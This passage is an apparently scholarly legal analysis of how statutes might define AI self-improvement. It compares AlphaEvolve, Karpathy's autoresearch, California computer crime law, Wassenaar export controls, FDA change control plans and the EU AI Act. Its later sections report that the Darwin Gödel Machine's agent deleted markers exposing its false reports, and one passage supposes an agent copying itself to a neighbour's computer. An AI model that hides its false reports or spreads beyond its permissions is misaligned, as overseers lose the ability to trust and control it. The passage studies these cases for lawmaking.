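3. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the new program.
4. The database stores promising programs with their scores for use in later prompts.

The published version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. A user can set increasingly difficult tests to eliminate weak candidates early. This saves a lot of computing, because a full evaluation may take around 100 hours of processor time.

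The method only works where a computer can grade the result. That excludes tasks that need manual experiments, but it includes much of the engineering that goes into training an AI model.

### AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini

Training Gemini involves a huge number of matrix multiplications, which a specialized program called a kernel carries out on Google's chips. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, using half of a set of matrix shapes that Google had collected from real use. Novikov and colleagues kept the other half to test the rule on shapes the search had not used.

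The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had taken up around 5 percent of training time. Novikov and colleagues also report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google made all of these measurements on its own systems, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

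Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists the models underlying AlphaEvolve among those whose training the system made more efficient. Novikov and colleagues go a little further and write that Gemini "optimizes its own training process". A prosecutor could cite that sentence as evidence of self-improvement. But the Gemini models that proposed the new rule did not change, and the benefit went to later training runs. Whether Gemini improved "itself" depends on whether a court treats successive versions of Gemini as the same system.

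It is also unclear whether any model became more capable. Faster training produces the same model sooner, and the model improves only if Google uses the saved time for more training. A definition that required a measured gain in ability might therefore exclude the best-known case of an AI system speeding up its own development.

At Google, AlphaEvolve also made one configuration of an attention kernel, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, 32 percent faster. Novikov and colleagues do not name the model that uses this configuration, so it may or may not be a Gemini model. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip, although other design software independently found the same improvement.

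### Where people remained

Novikov and colleagues write that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals, because hidden constraints often came to light only after the first results. This human work gives legislators a reason to treat AlphaEvolve as a tool, although people refine the goals before and between searches and do not approve each edit.

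People checked the final results more thoroughly when the risk was higher. Experts confirmed that the final attention code gave correct answers for every possible input, and chip designers checked the circuit. The tiling rule needed less checking because a bad choice can slow the kernel but cannot change its answers. This puts AlphaEvolve in the large middle group that Chen and colleagues described, where people check outcomes but not each change.

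The search program mostly stays the same, except that AlphaEvolve can let the language model suggest instructions for its own prompts. It evolves these instructions in a separate database alongside the solutions. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off in a matrix multiplication test, the results got worse. A definition of self-modification that includes prompts would cover AlphaEvolve because of this feature, even if it had never affected Gemini's training.

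AlphaEvolve also performs better with stronger language models, so the process could become recursive. A better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at searching, and AlphaEvolve could then find further improvements to Gemini. The gains so far are too small to have much effect even when combined. Ten successive improvements of 1 percent each would cut training time by less than 10 percent.

Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to customers generally in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google Cloud reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its own models, far more than Google's 1 percent gain. If a statute puts duties on whoever "develops" a self-improving system, it is unclear whether those duties would apply to Google, Klarna or neither.

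Licensing Google's product would not adequately replace a definition, because others have published similar programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three that are open-source: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a much smaller example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. In it, a coding agent such as Claude or Codex tries to improve the training of a small language model on one GPU (Karpathy, 2026). Only three files matter. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model's design and training procedure. It must not change prepare.py, because that file contains the data preparation and the test. The human edits program.md, which gives the agent its instructions in plain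 English.

Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or about 100 overnight. The agent changes the script, trains the model and checks how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions" on the coding agent, apparently so that it will not stop to ask for approval. The README opens with a mock history from the future in which the code has become "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". The real agent edits a single file, a limit Karpathy chose partly to keep the changes easy to review.

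Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 changes that improved training. Applying them to a larger model cut its training time by 11 percent. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

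Ferreira and colleagues tested a version of this claim. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU training time on Karpathy's task and repeated every run three times. Some methods could adjust only the 14 hyperparameters, while the coding agents could rewrite the script. A lower score is better.

| Method | What it can change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's original settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
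| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Coding agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Training script | 0.9814 |
| Coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training script | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE, a 2011 method that uses no language model, did as well as an agent running one of the strongest models of early 2026. The difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Centaur, the best method, combines the two approaches. A classical search proposes the settings, and on 30 percent of trials a language model receives the proposal and may override it.

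The trained model has only about 50 million weights, and newer language models may well do better as agents, so the result may not hold in a large laboratory. But the comparison shows a problem with any definition that depends on an AI agent directing the search. Such a definition would cover the coding agent and exempt TPE, although both improved the same model by the same amount and no human reviewed any trial.

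### What separates AutoML from a recursive loop

Grid search, AutoML-Zero and autoresearch all run their trials without human review, and a model that trained its own successor could do the same. A statute therefore can't distinguish between them by who approves each change, and a ban on unreviewed improvement would stop the engineer's 64 overnight runs.

A definition that requires a system to change and improve itself would exclude AutoML, which changes and improves a different model. But it would also exclude the case that worries legislators most, I. J. Good's machine, because that machine designs other machines. Scale is not a reliable test either. The 2016 architecture search used 800 GPUs for two weeks and was not recursive, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself for $22,000.

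They differ in whether the improved system runs the next round. Zoph and Le's image classifiers never designed a network, and the small model in autoresearch cannot edit its own training script. Ferreira and colleagues call the model that directs a search the optimizer and the model it tunes the optimizee. In these terms, a loop becomes recursive when an optimizee becomes the optimizer. An investigator could establish when that happened from records of which model the search program called.

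AlphaEvolve is still a difficult case. It can run on any suitable language model, so Google could replace Gemini 2.0 with a later Gemini that trained faster because of AlphaEvolve's tiling rule. The improved system would then be running the next round, even though AlphaEvolve had saved only 1 percent of its training time and people had done most of the other work. If a statute's definition depends on whether the improved system runs the next round, the statute has to state how much of the improvement must come from the earlier system. Without a minimum, one tiling rule would be enough to bring Google under the law, but a high minimum would let a developer stay outside it by leaving part of the work to people.

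## Computer contaminant and intrusion software laws

Lawmakers have tried before to define software by what it does to code. More than thirty years ago, California made it a crime to introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer, and in 2013 a group of exporting countries defined "intrusion software" to control trade in surveillance tools. Both definitions describe technical acts that ordinary programs also perform. California's definition is workable because it also depends on whether the owner agreed. The 2013 definition met so much opposition that the United States took more than eight years to put it into effect.

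### California's definition of a computer contaminant

Section 502 of the California Penal Code, which covers most computer crime in the state, defines a computer contaminant as any set of computer instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" within a computer or network "without the intent or permission of the owner of the information" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). Contaminants "include, but are not limited to" viruses and worms, which the section describes as "self-replicating or self-propagating".

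Self-replication is therefore only an example. A program that secretly records passwords is a contaminant even if it never copies itself, and a backup tool that copies itself along with the rest of the disk is not, as long as the owner wants the backup. The verbs in the definition's first sentence exclude very little, since word processors modify information and browsers transmit it, so only the words about permission separate these programs from a virus.

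*Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (DeGroot, 1991) lists the "criminalization of computer contamination" among the changes. An act of August 2009 used the present wording of the definition (California Legislature, 2009), and only the paragraph number has changed since. The definition has probably lasted because it names no particular technique.

Several offenses in section 502 contain the words "without permission". The contaminant offense does not, and applies to any person who "knowingly introduces" a contaminant into a computer. However, the definition of a contaminant requires that the owner did not give permission. An unpermitted change to a program, even a harmless one, raises the maximum fine for a first offense from $5,000 to $10,000, because the section counts any alteration of a program as an "injury".

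The section was not written with AI models in mind, and some of its terms fit them better than others. It defines a computer program as instructions "and related data", which would probably include a model's weights. But it defines a contaminant as a set of "computer instructions", with no mention of data, so someone who secretly replaced the weights on another person's machine could argue that the new weights were not a contaminant. Other offenses in the section, such as altering data without permission, would still apply.

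### The updater and AutoGPT under California's law

Chromium's updater, which replaces itself with new versions from a server, closely resembles a worm. The person who installed the browser, or an administrator, agreed to automatic updates, so the updater is not a contaminant. Nearly the same code could be a contaminant if the user had switched updates off and the publisher had shipped a version designed to ignore that setting.

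The statute does not specify how detailed the permission has to be. Users who accept automatic updates agree to changes that nobody has written yet. If a court required separate permission for each change, most automatic updates would be illegal, so general permission in advance is presumably enough.

AutoGPT on its user's own machine is also outside the definition. By default the user authorizes every action, and in continuous mode the user gives permission once, at the start. If an agent in continuous mode overwrites AutoGPT's source code or deletes the only copy of a spreadsheet, there has been no crime, even though the user did not intend either result. Nobody designed AutoGPT to act without its user's permission, and the person who introduced it into the computer also owns the files.

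If the agent instead writes a script that copies AutoGPT to a neighbor's computer, the script is probably a contaminant, since the neighbor didn't permit it. But the offense requires a person to have knowingly introduced the contaminant, and the user may have known only the goal, such as "find more computing power". A prosecutor could then be unable to charge anyone. A law on self-improvement would have the same gap if it punished only people who knowingly caused a particular change.

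A separate exemption protects acts within the scope of lawful employment, meaning acts "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". An engineer whose job is to run a self-modifying agent on an employer's computers could therefore rely on both this exemption and the employer's permission.

### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies and control their export under their own laws. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Britain and France responded by negotiating the addition of intrusion software to the lists in 2013, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018).

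The definition has two parts. First, somebody must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox. Second, the software must do at least one of the following:

1. extract data from a computer or other device that can connect to a network, or modify system or user data;
2. modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs "externally provided instructions".

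An execution path is the sequence of instructions a program follows as it runs. Suppose a photo viewer has a bug in how it reads files. An attacker sends a malformed photo that overwrites part of the program's memory. The program then leaves the path its developers intended and runs the attacker's instructions, which are hidden in the file.

The definition excludes several kinds of product by name, including debuggers, reverse engineering tools, software that enforces copyright restrictions, and hypervisors, which let one machine run several operating systems. The list gives the makers of these products certainty, but it also suggests that the drafters knew their general wording was too broad. A new kind of tool gets no protection until somebody adds it to the list.

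The controls applied to equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. Just Security describes this as an attempt to separate exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, from the much larger systems that surveillance requires. A law could similarly regulate the program that searches for improvements but not the models it produces. But if the definition of "intrusion software" is too broad, the definition of "software for generating intrusion software" is also too broad, because it depends on the first.

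### The 2015 proposal and the researchers' objections

On May 20, 2015, the US Commerce Department published a proposal to adopt the definition, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register. According to the proposal, the controls would cover penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The department accepted comments until July 20 and received almost 300.

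The department later grouped the complaints under three headings in the Federal Register (2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items the department wanted to control. Many objected to the burden of licensing legitimate work, and many warned that controlling technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research.

Bratus, Capelis and two other computer security researchers argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ... At Risk* (2014) that changing a program's execution path is as basic to software engineering as sawing is to carpentry. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and redirects a running program. Engineers use it to patch, monitor and debug software. The researchers also cited BlackICE, the first personal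 firewall for Windows, which installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path.

These examples are less decisive than Bratus and colleagues suggest. The definition also requires that the software be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and redirecting a program for debugging does not obviously do either. A just-in-time compiler would fall outside the definition for the same reason. But this first requirement does little to exempt security researchers. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) pointed out that attack techniques that cannot get past current protections are already obsolete, so researchers study the ones that can. Ransomware also uses protective measures, which defenders have to defeat to recover a victim's files.

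Bratus objected more fundamentally to the word "standard". No one can tell from a program's code which execution path is the standard one. It cannot simply be the most common path, because programs must also handle rare errors correctly. That leaves the path the developers intended, but the drafters had wanted to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intent. Developers may not have written down what they intended, and some have disowned a feature as a mistake more than 20 years after it appeared, once attackers had found a use for it. A security patch also changes a program's execution path to run instructions from outside, so the technical description fits patches as well as attacks.

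A definition that depended on departure from a program's standard behavior would cover a program that changed itself by accident and exempt one that its developers had built to do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, exists to rewrite its own agents, so a rewrite is part of its standard operation. Similarly, AutoGPT runs commands that a language model sends from another company's servers. These are clearly externally provided instructions, but running them is what AutoGPT normally does. A statute that referred to changes "beyond the system's intended design" would have the same problem.

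### The 2017 changes and the later US rule

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in 2016 the United States tried to renegotiate the text. The other members had already put the 2013 controls into their own laws, according to The Hill, and the first attempt failed. The members agreed to changes in December 2017.

One change excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exclusions depend on the purpose of the exchange and who receives the technology. A description of a flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker for repair, but selling it to a surveillance company may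 require a license.

The other main change excluded software whose only function is to deliver updates or upgrades, on two conditions. The update must operate only with the authorization of the owner or administrator of the system that receives it. The updated software must also not be intrusion software or a controlled tool for generating, commanding or delivering it.

The controls also refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, where the 2013 text had "operation" and "communication with". The new wording is narrower, since many harmless programs communicate with other software but few direct an intrusion. It probably predates December 2017, the date given by the Commerce Department and Hinck, because the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) does not list it and Singapore government slides on the Arrangement's changes from 2012 to 2016 already include it.

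The members added exclusions but kept the broad technical definition of intrusion software, which still refers to the standard execution path. Hinck doubted that the changes would help legitimate security tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on October 21, 2021, and this time received 12 comments. The controls took effect on March 7, 2022, and a final rule followed on May 26. In the Federal Register (2022), the department declined to widen the two research exclusions, as some commenters requested, because it believed that much of the work they were worried about was not subject to the controls. The fall from almost 300 comments to 12 suggests that the revisions satisfied most critics, although the later comment period was shorter and some critics may have lost interest.

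The US rule refers to permission a second time in its licensing conditions. It allows most exports of these tools without an individual license, but not if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use them against an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". California's statute had relied on a similar permission requirement for decades.

Bratus and colleagues proposed a more exact version in 2014. They wanted to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software that sends out data it did not create. Software would be exempt if a user or administrator had given "informed permission" through an interface that made clear the purpose and scope of the access and named everyone who would receive the data. This would settle most of the questions about automatic updates that California leaves open by using the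 word "permission" without defining it. It would also require more of software companies, since a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

### When the owner consents to self-improvement

Both laws support the view that if ordinary software commonly performs a technical act, a statutory definition based on that act needs a second element, such as permission, purpose or recipient, to pick out the harmful cases. "Modifies its own code" and "improves an AI model" both describe such acts.

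A statute that copied the permission element of these laws and prohibited only unauthorized self-improvement would exempt developers who improve their own systems. A company that has one model train the next owns the computers, the code and both sets of weights, and it wants the result. Zhang and colleagues also consented to the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, as does an engineer who runs a grid search overnight. Permission separates an updater from a worm because the worm's victim is usually the owner of the computer. Legislators who worry about recursive self-improvement are mainly concerned with harm to everyone else, and the owner cannot consent for those people.

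Limiting the scope of permission would help in some cases. Zhang and colleagues had permitted edits in general, but had not permitted an agent to delete the markers that exposed its false reports, so a rule based on informed permission could cover that deletion. However, a developer could avoid the rule by giving broader instructions.

Defining the software by a purpose of improvement has a similar weakness, because the engineer with the grid search also wants a better model. A purpose of evading oversight is more useful. The first part of the intrusion software definition, about avoiding detection or defeating protections, does not mention the owner's consent, and its words "designed or modified" do not require that a human made the modification. The agent that deleted the markers comes close to meeting this part of the definition. A defendant could reply that a scoring program is not a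 "monitoring tool", since the definition's examples are antivirus software and firewalls, or that the agent was trying to raise its score and not to conceal anything. A clause of this kind would also miss a model that trained its successor openly while the developer watched.

In export law, the recipient is the person or government that obtains the software. A company improving its own model may send nothing to anyone, so the idea of a recipient has to change to cover self-improvement. A drafter could look at which system receives the improvement and whether that system will carry out the next round.

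The second condition in the 2017 exclusion for updates may be the most useful model for a law on self-improvement. Under that condition, an update loses its exemption if the updated software is itself intrusion software, even if the owner authorized the update. A self-improvement law could likewise exempt authorized changes unless the resulting system passed a stated test of ability or could carry out further improvements itself. That exemption would be harder to apply, because developers often cannot tell what a new set of weights can do until training has finished, whereas engineers usually know what an update will install before they release it. The law would therefore need to cover developers before anyone knew whether their changes were exempt.

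## Change rules in medical device law and the EU AI Act

Medical device regulators already deal with changes whose effects nobody knows beforehand, such as retraining a diagnostic model. US law lets a device's manufacturer agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make and which tests they must pass. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale, and the European Commission has added a numerical test for anyone who modifies someone else's model. These rules allow for software changes and define which ones need new approval.

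### Section 515C and change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. A company must show that the riskiest devices are safe and effective. Many others go through a quicker process called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. A significant change to either kind of device can require another filing.

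Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a company can make a planned change that would otherwise require a new filing if the change is "consistent with" a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has accepted. The section does not mention AI or define self-modification. Each plan describes the changes it permits, so Congress in effect left the definition to the company and the FDA, which settle on a new one for each device. This works because the FDA reviews the device anyway. The United States has no comparable licensing system for AI models generally, so a statute on self-improvement could not copy the approach without giving some agency the power to approve plans.

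Two conditions in the section would be useful in an AI statute. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot sell a poor first version by promising to improve it. And only the version that the FDA originally approved or cleared can serve as a predicate for a later device. Otherwise each new device would only have to resemble the latest modified version of the previous one, and small changes could add up to a device very different from any the FDA had examined. An AI statute could likewise require each new version of a system to be compared with the last version a regulator reviewed, rather than the version immediately before it.

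The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods the company will use to develop, validate and implement them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

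Section 515C does not require a person to examine each change before it takes effect. The FDA's first draft of the guidance, from April 2023, covered changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make by hand, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. A device could therefore, in principle, retrain, test and update itself under an accepted plan without a person reviewing each change first. People would have exercised judgment earlier, when they wrote the plan and when the FDA reviewed it.

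Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found this in a study covering 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Some companies may find the plans hard to write, and others may rarely retrain their models.

### A diagnostic model inside and outside its plan

Suppose a company sells a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The FDA-cleared version finds 90 percent of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones (both figures are illustrative). The company expected to collect more photographs, so it submitted a plan with its original application.

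In the first part, the company says it will retrain the model twice a year on new photographs from the two camera models it already supports, changing only the weights. In the second part, it promises to test each new version on 3,000 photographs that it never uses for training. In every age group, a new version must find at least 90 percent of diseased eyes and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of healthy ones. In the third part, the company notes that retraining on one clinic's patients could make the program worse for others, and that extra false alarms would send healthy people to specialists. It explains how the tests by age group and the option of restoring the previous version reduce those risks.

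The first retrained version finds 93 percent of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy ones, so the company can release it without another filing. The second finds 95 percent, more than any earlier version, but wrongly flags 14 percent of healthy eyes, so the company may not release it under the plan. Under a definition that depended on "improvement," people could disagree about whether the second version qualified. The plan avoids that dispute because the company committed in advance to thresholds for both rates.

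Next, the company retrains the model on photographs from a smartphone attachment, and the result passes every test. The change is still outside the plan, because the plan named two cameras and the test photographs came from those cameras. A version that also detected glaucoma, another eye disease, would be outside the plan too, however accurate it was. The company would need new permission from the FDA to sell either version.

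The FDA knows what the program is for, what data it will learn from, and how badly it can perform before the company has to keep it off the market. An approved change is foreseeable in this sense, even if nobody can foresee its technical details. For example, no one at the agency could have predicted how the first retraining would alter individual weights, and the plan does not require them to.

### Adaptiveness and substantial modification

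The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3 as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

Because of the word "may", no one has to prove that a system is adaptive, and a model whose weights never change after release can still be an AI system. Adaptiveness is also not sufficient, because the system must infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. The recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which should exempt Chromium's updater and a just-in-time compiler even though both change code. AutoGPT would qualify as an AI system because its language model makes inferences.

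The act gives self-change legal consequences through another term, "substantial modification". This is a change after the system has gone on sale or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment and education, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a modification generally takes over the provider's duties.

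Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations.

The AI Act would treat the retina program much as US law does. The planned retraining would not be a substantial modification, but adding glaucoma would change the program's purpose and require a new assessment. The smartphone version would need a new assessment under the Act only if the change affected compliance, for example by making the program less accurate, though the EU's separate medical device rules would also apply.

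A US company submits its plan for future changes to the FDA for approval. Under the AI Act, providers do the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including recruitment. These providers have good reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible, and no outside body has to approve the description before the product goes on sale. A legislator who adopted the European wording for self-improving AI would probably need to add outside approval.

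### The 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in effect since July 27, 2026, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and until August 2, 2028 for safety components in products. Its summary of the amendments lists no change to the definition of substantial modification.

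Systems already in service before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether ordinary learning changes a system's "design". A provider could argue that a model that adjusts its weights every night keeps its original design. On that reading, an older system could learn for years without coming under the rules.

The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". A function that only assists users or optimizes performance will not automatically make a system high-risk, provided that its failure would not endanger health or safety. Much self-tuning software in machines has only such functions, so the change probably makes the act less over-inclusive. Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends partly on what happens when the function fails, and self-adjustment alone does not decide it.

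### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

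Many companies take an existing model and train it further, and the act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses one third of the original training compute:

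C_mod > C_orig / 3

The Commission uses a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, so training a model with P weights on D tokens takes C ≈ 6 × P × D operations. If the modifier trains all the weights of the same model, 6 and P cancel out and the test becomes D_mod > D_orig / 3. The modifier then meets the test only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

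One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. Anyone who modified this model would become a provider if the modification used more than 1.2 × 10^23 operations, equivalent to training on 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 10^19 operations, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the threshold.

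Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission uses 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The second row for each kind of model in the table shows the effect.

| Original model | What the modifier knows | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10^23 operations, no systemic risk | The original compute | 1.2 × 10^23 |
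| The same model | Neither the figure nor an estimate | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | The original compute | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| The same model | Neither the figure nor an estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A modifier who knows less therefore usually faces a stricter test, which gives it a reason to ask the original developer for the number.

A modifier who passes the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and any new data used. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third figure. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has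 been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

Repeated small changes would be difficult to classify. Suppose a modifier trains a model ten times, each time with a tenth of the original compute. Each round is well below the threshold, but together they use as much compute as the original training run. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and do not specify whether successive rounds add up. A statute on self-improvement would have to settle this, because a self-improving system is likely to make many small changes.

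The test also applies only to somebody other than the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company whose model retrained its own weights would therefore never create a new model under this rule, however much compute the retraining used. The company's existing duties would continue, including continuous assessment of systemic risk where that applies. A successor system that began with a new large training run would normally count as a separate model, even if the earlier model had planned the whole run. But the duties depend on the company placing the model on the EU market, and a company that used the successor only internally, to build the next model, could argue that it had never done so.

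### Compute from AI-run experiments

Under an annex to the Commission's guidelines, only operations that directly contribute to changes in the weights count toward the computing total for most models. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider uses a broader total, which can include computing used to produce synthetic training data. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Evaluations do not count, nor does the original training of a parent model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

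The annex also excludes computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research experiments that lead to more efficient training. This made sense when people ran the experiments, but in Karpathy's autoresearch a coding agent ran 700 experiments and kept the changes that worked. If an agent both finds an improvement and applies it, no human has to learn anything, and the exclusion does not clearly apply. A developer might then have to count the computing used for those experiments towards the 10^25 threshold.

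The Commission may not have intended this result, and a developer could argue that the experiments were evaluation. But the wording separates research that informs people from research that feeds directly into the next model, which is close to the distinction a law on recursive self-improvement needs. An investigator could apply that distinction by checking a laboratory's records of which person or system approved each change to the training code.

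### The Darwin Gödel Machine under these rules

The EU test for modifiers depends on training compute, so it never applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses none, even though the system's score on SWE-bench more than doubled. The Commission's underlying question, whether the model's capabilities changed significantly, does not cover the system either, because only its agent code changed. Anthropic, which made the model, would remain the model's provider.

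The Commission recognizes that tools affect what a model can do. It advises providers who argue that their model is not among the most advanced to include information about "expected tool use". But this information describes a model that is about to be sold, and someone who later builds better tools for the model does not become its provider as a result.

Substantial modification fits better because it covers changes to a whole AI system, including agent code. The high-risk rules would probably not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine itself, since it is a research project and writing software is not a listed use. But suppose a recruitment company sold a high-risk screening agent that edited its own code in the same way. An edit that let the agent view selected lines of a file would be unlikely to affect compliance. An edit that deleted the markers exposing the agent's false reports would probably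 affect compliance with the act's requirements on record-keeping and accuracy, which would make it a substantial modification even though it raised the agent's score.

The company would still have to notice each edit, and a person or an automatic check would have to compare it with the act's requirements before the new version goes into use. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not include this comparison.

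### Approving a search in advance

The company could try to get the whole search approved beforehand, as the maker of the retina program did with its retraining. This would be fairly easy for a search over settings. A plan could list the 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training script, the permitted range for each and the final test. The reviewer would know everything the search was allowed to change, though not which combination would be selected.

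Planned modifications are much harder to describe usefully for an agent that can rewrite any of its own Python code. "The agent may make any edit that raises its score" describes them completely but gives a reviewer almost nothing to assess. The company would have to restrict which edits the agent can make, for example by blocking changes to the tests, the logs or the safety checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such protection for the markers that its agent deleted.

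Even a protected test becomes less reliable when a search uses it many times. Suppose each substandard version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, independently of the others. If the company tests two such versions a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent (1 − 0.95²). If a search tests 80, the chance rises to about 98 percent (1 − 0.95^80). A plan for an automated search would therefore have to limit the number of candidates, set a stricter standard or test the winner on fresh data.

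Recursion causes a further difficulty because it can alter the method a company uses to develop changes, which the second part of an FDA plan describes. Ordinary retraining uses the same method for each version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, each new agent can become the one that writes the next change, so the search replaces the method that the regulator assessed as it goes on. A regulator could approve a fixed number of rounds and require a new filing after that, but it could not sensibly approve an unlimited number based on how the first agent behaved.

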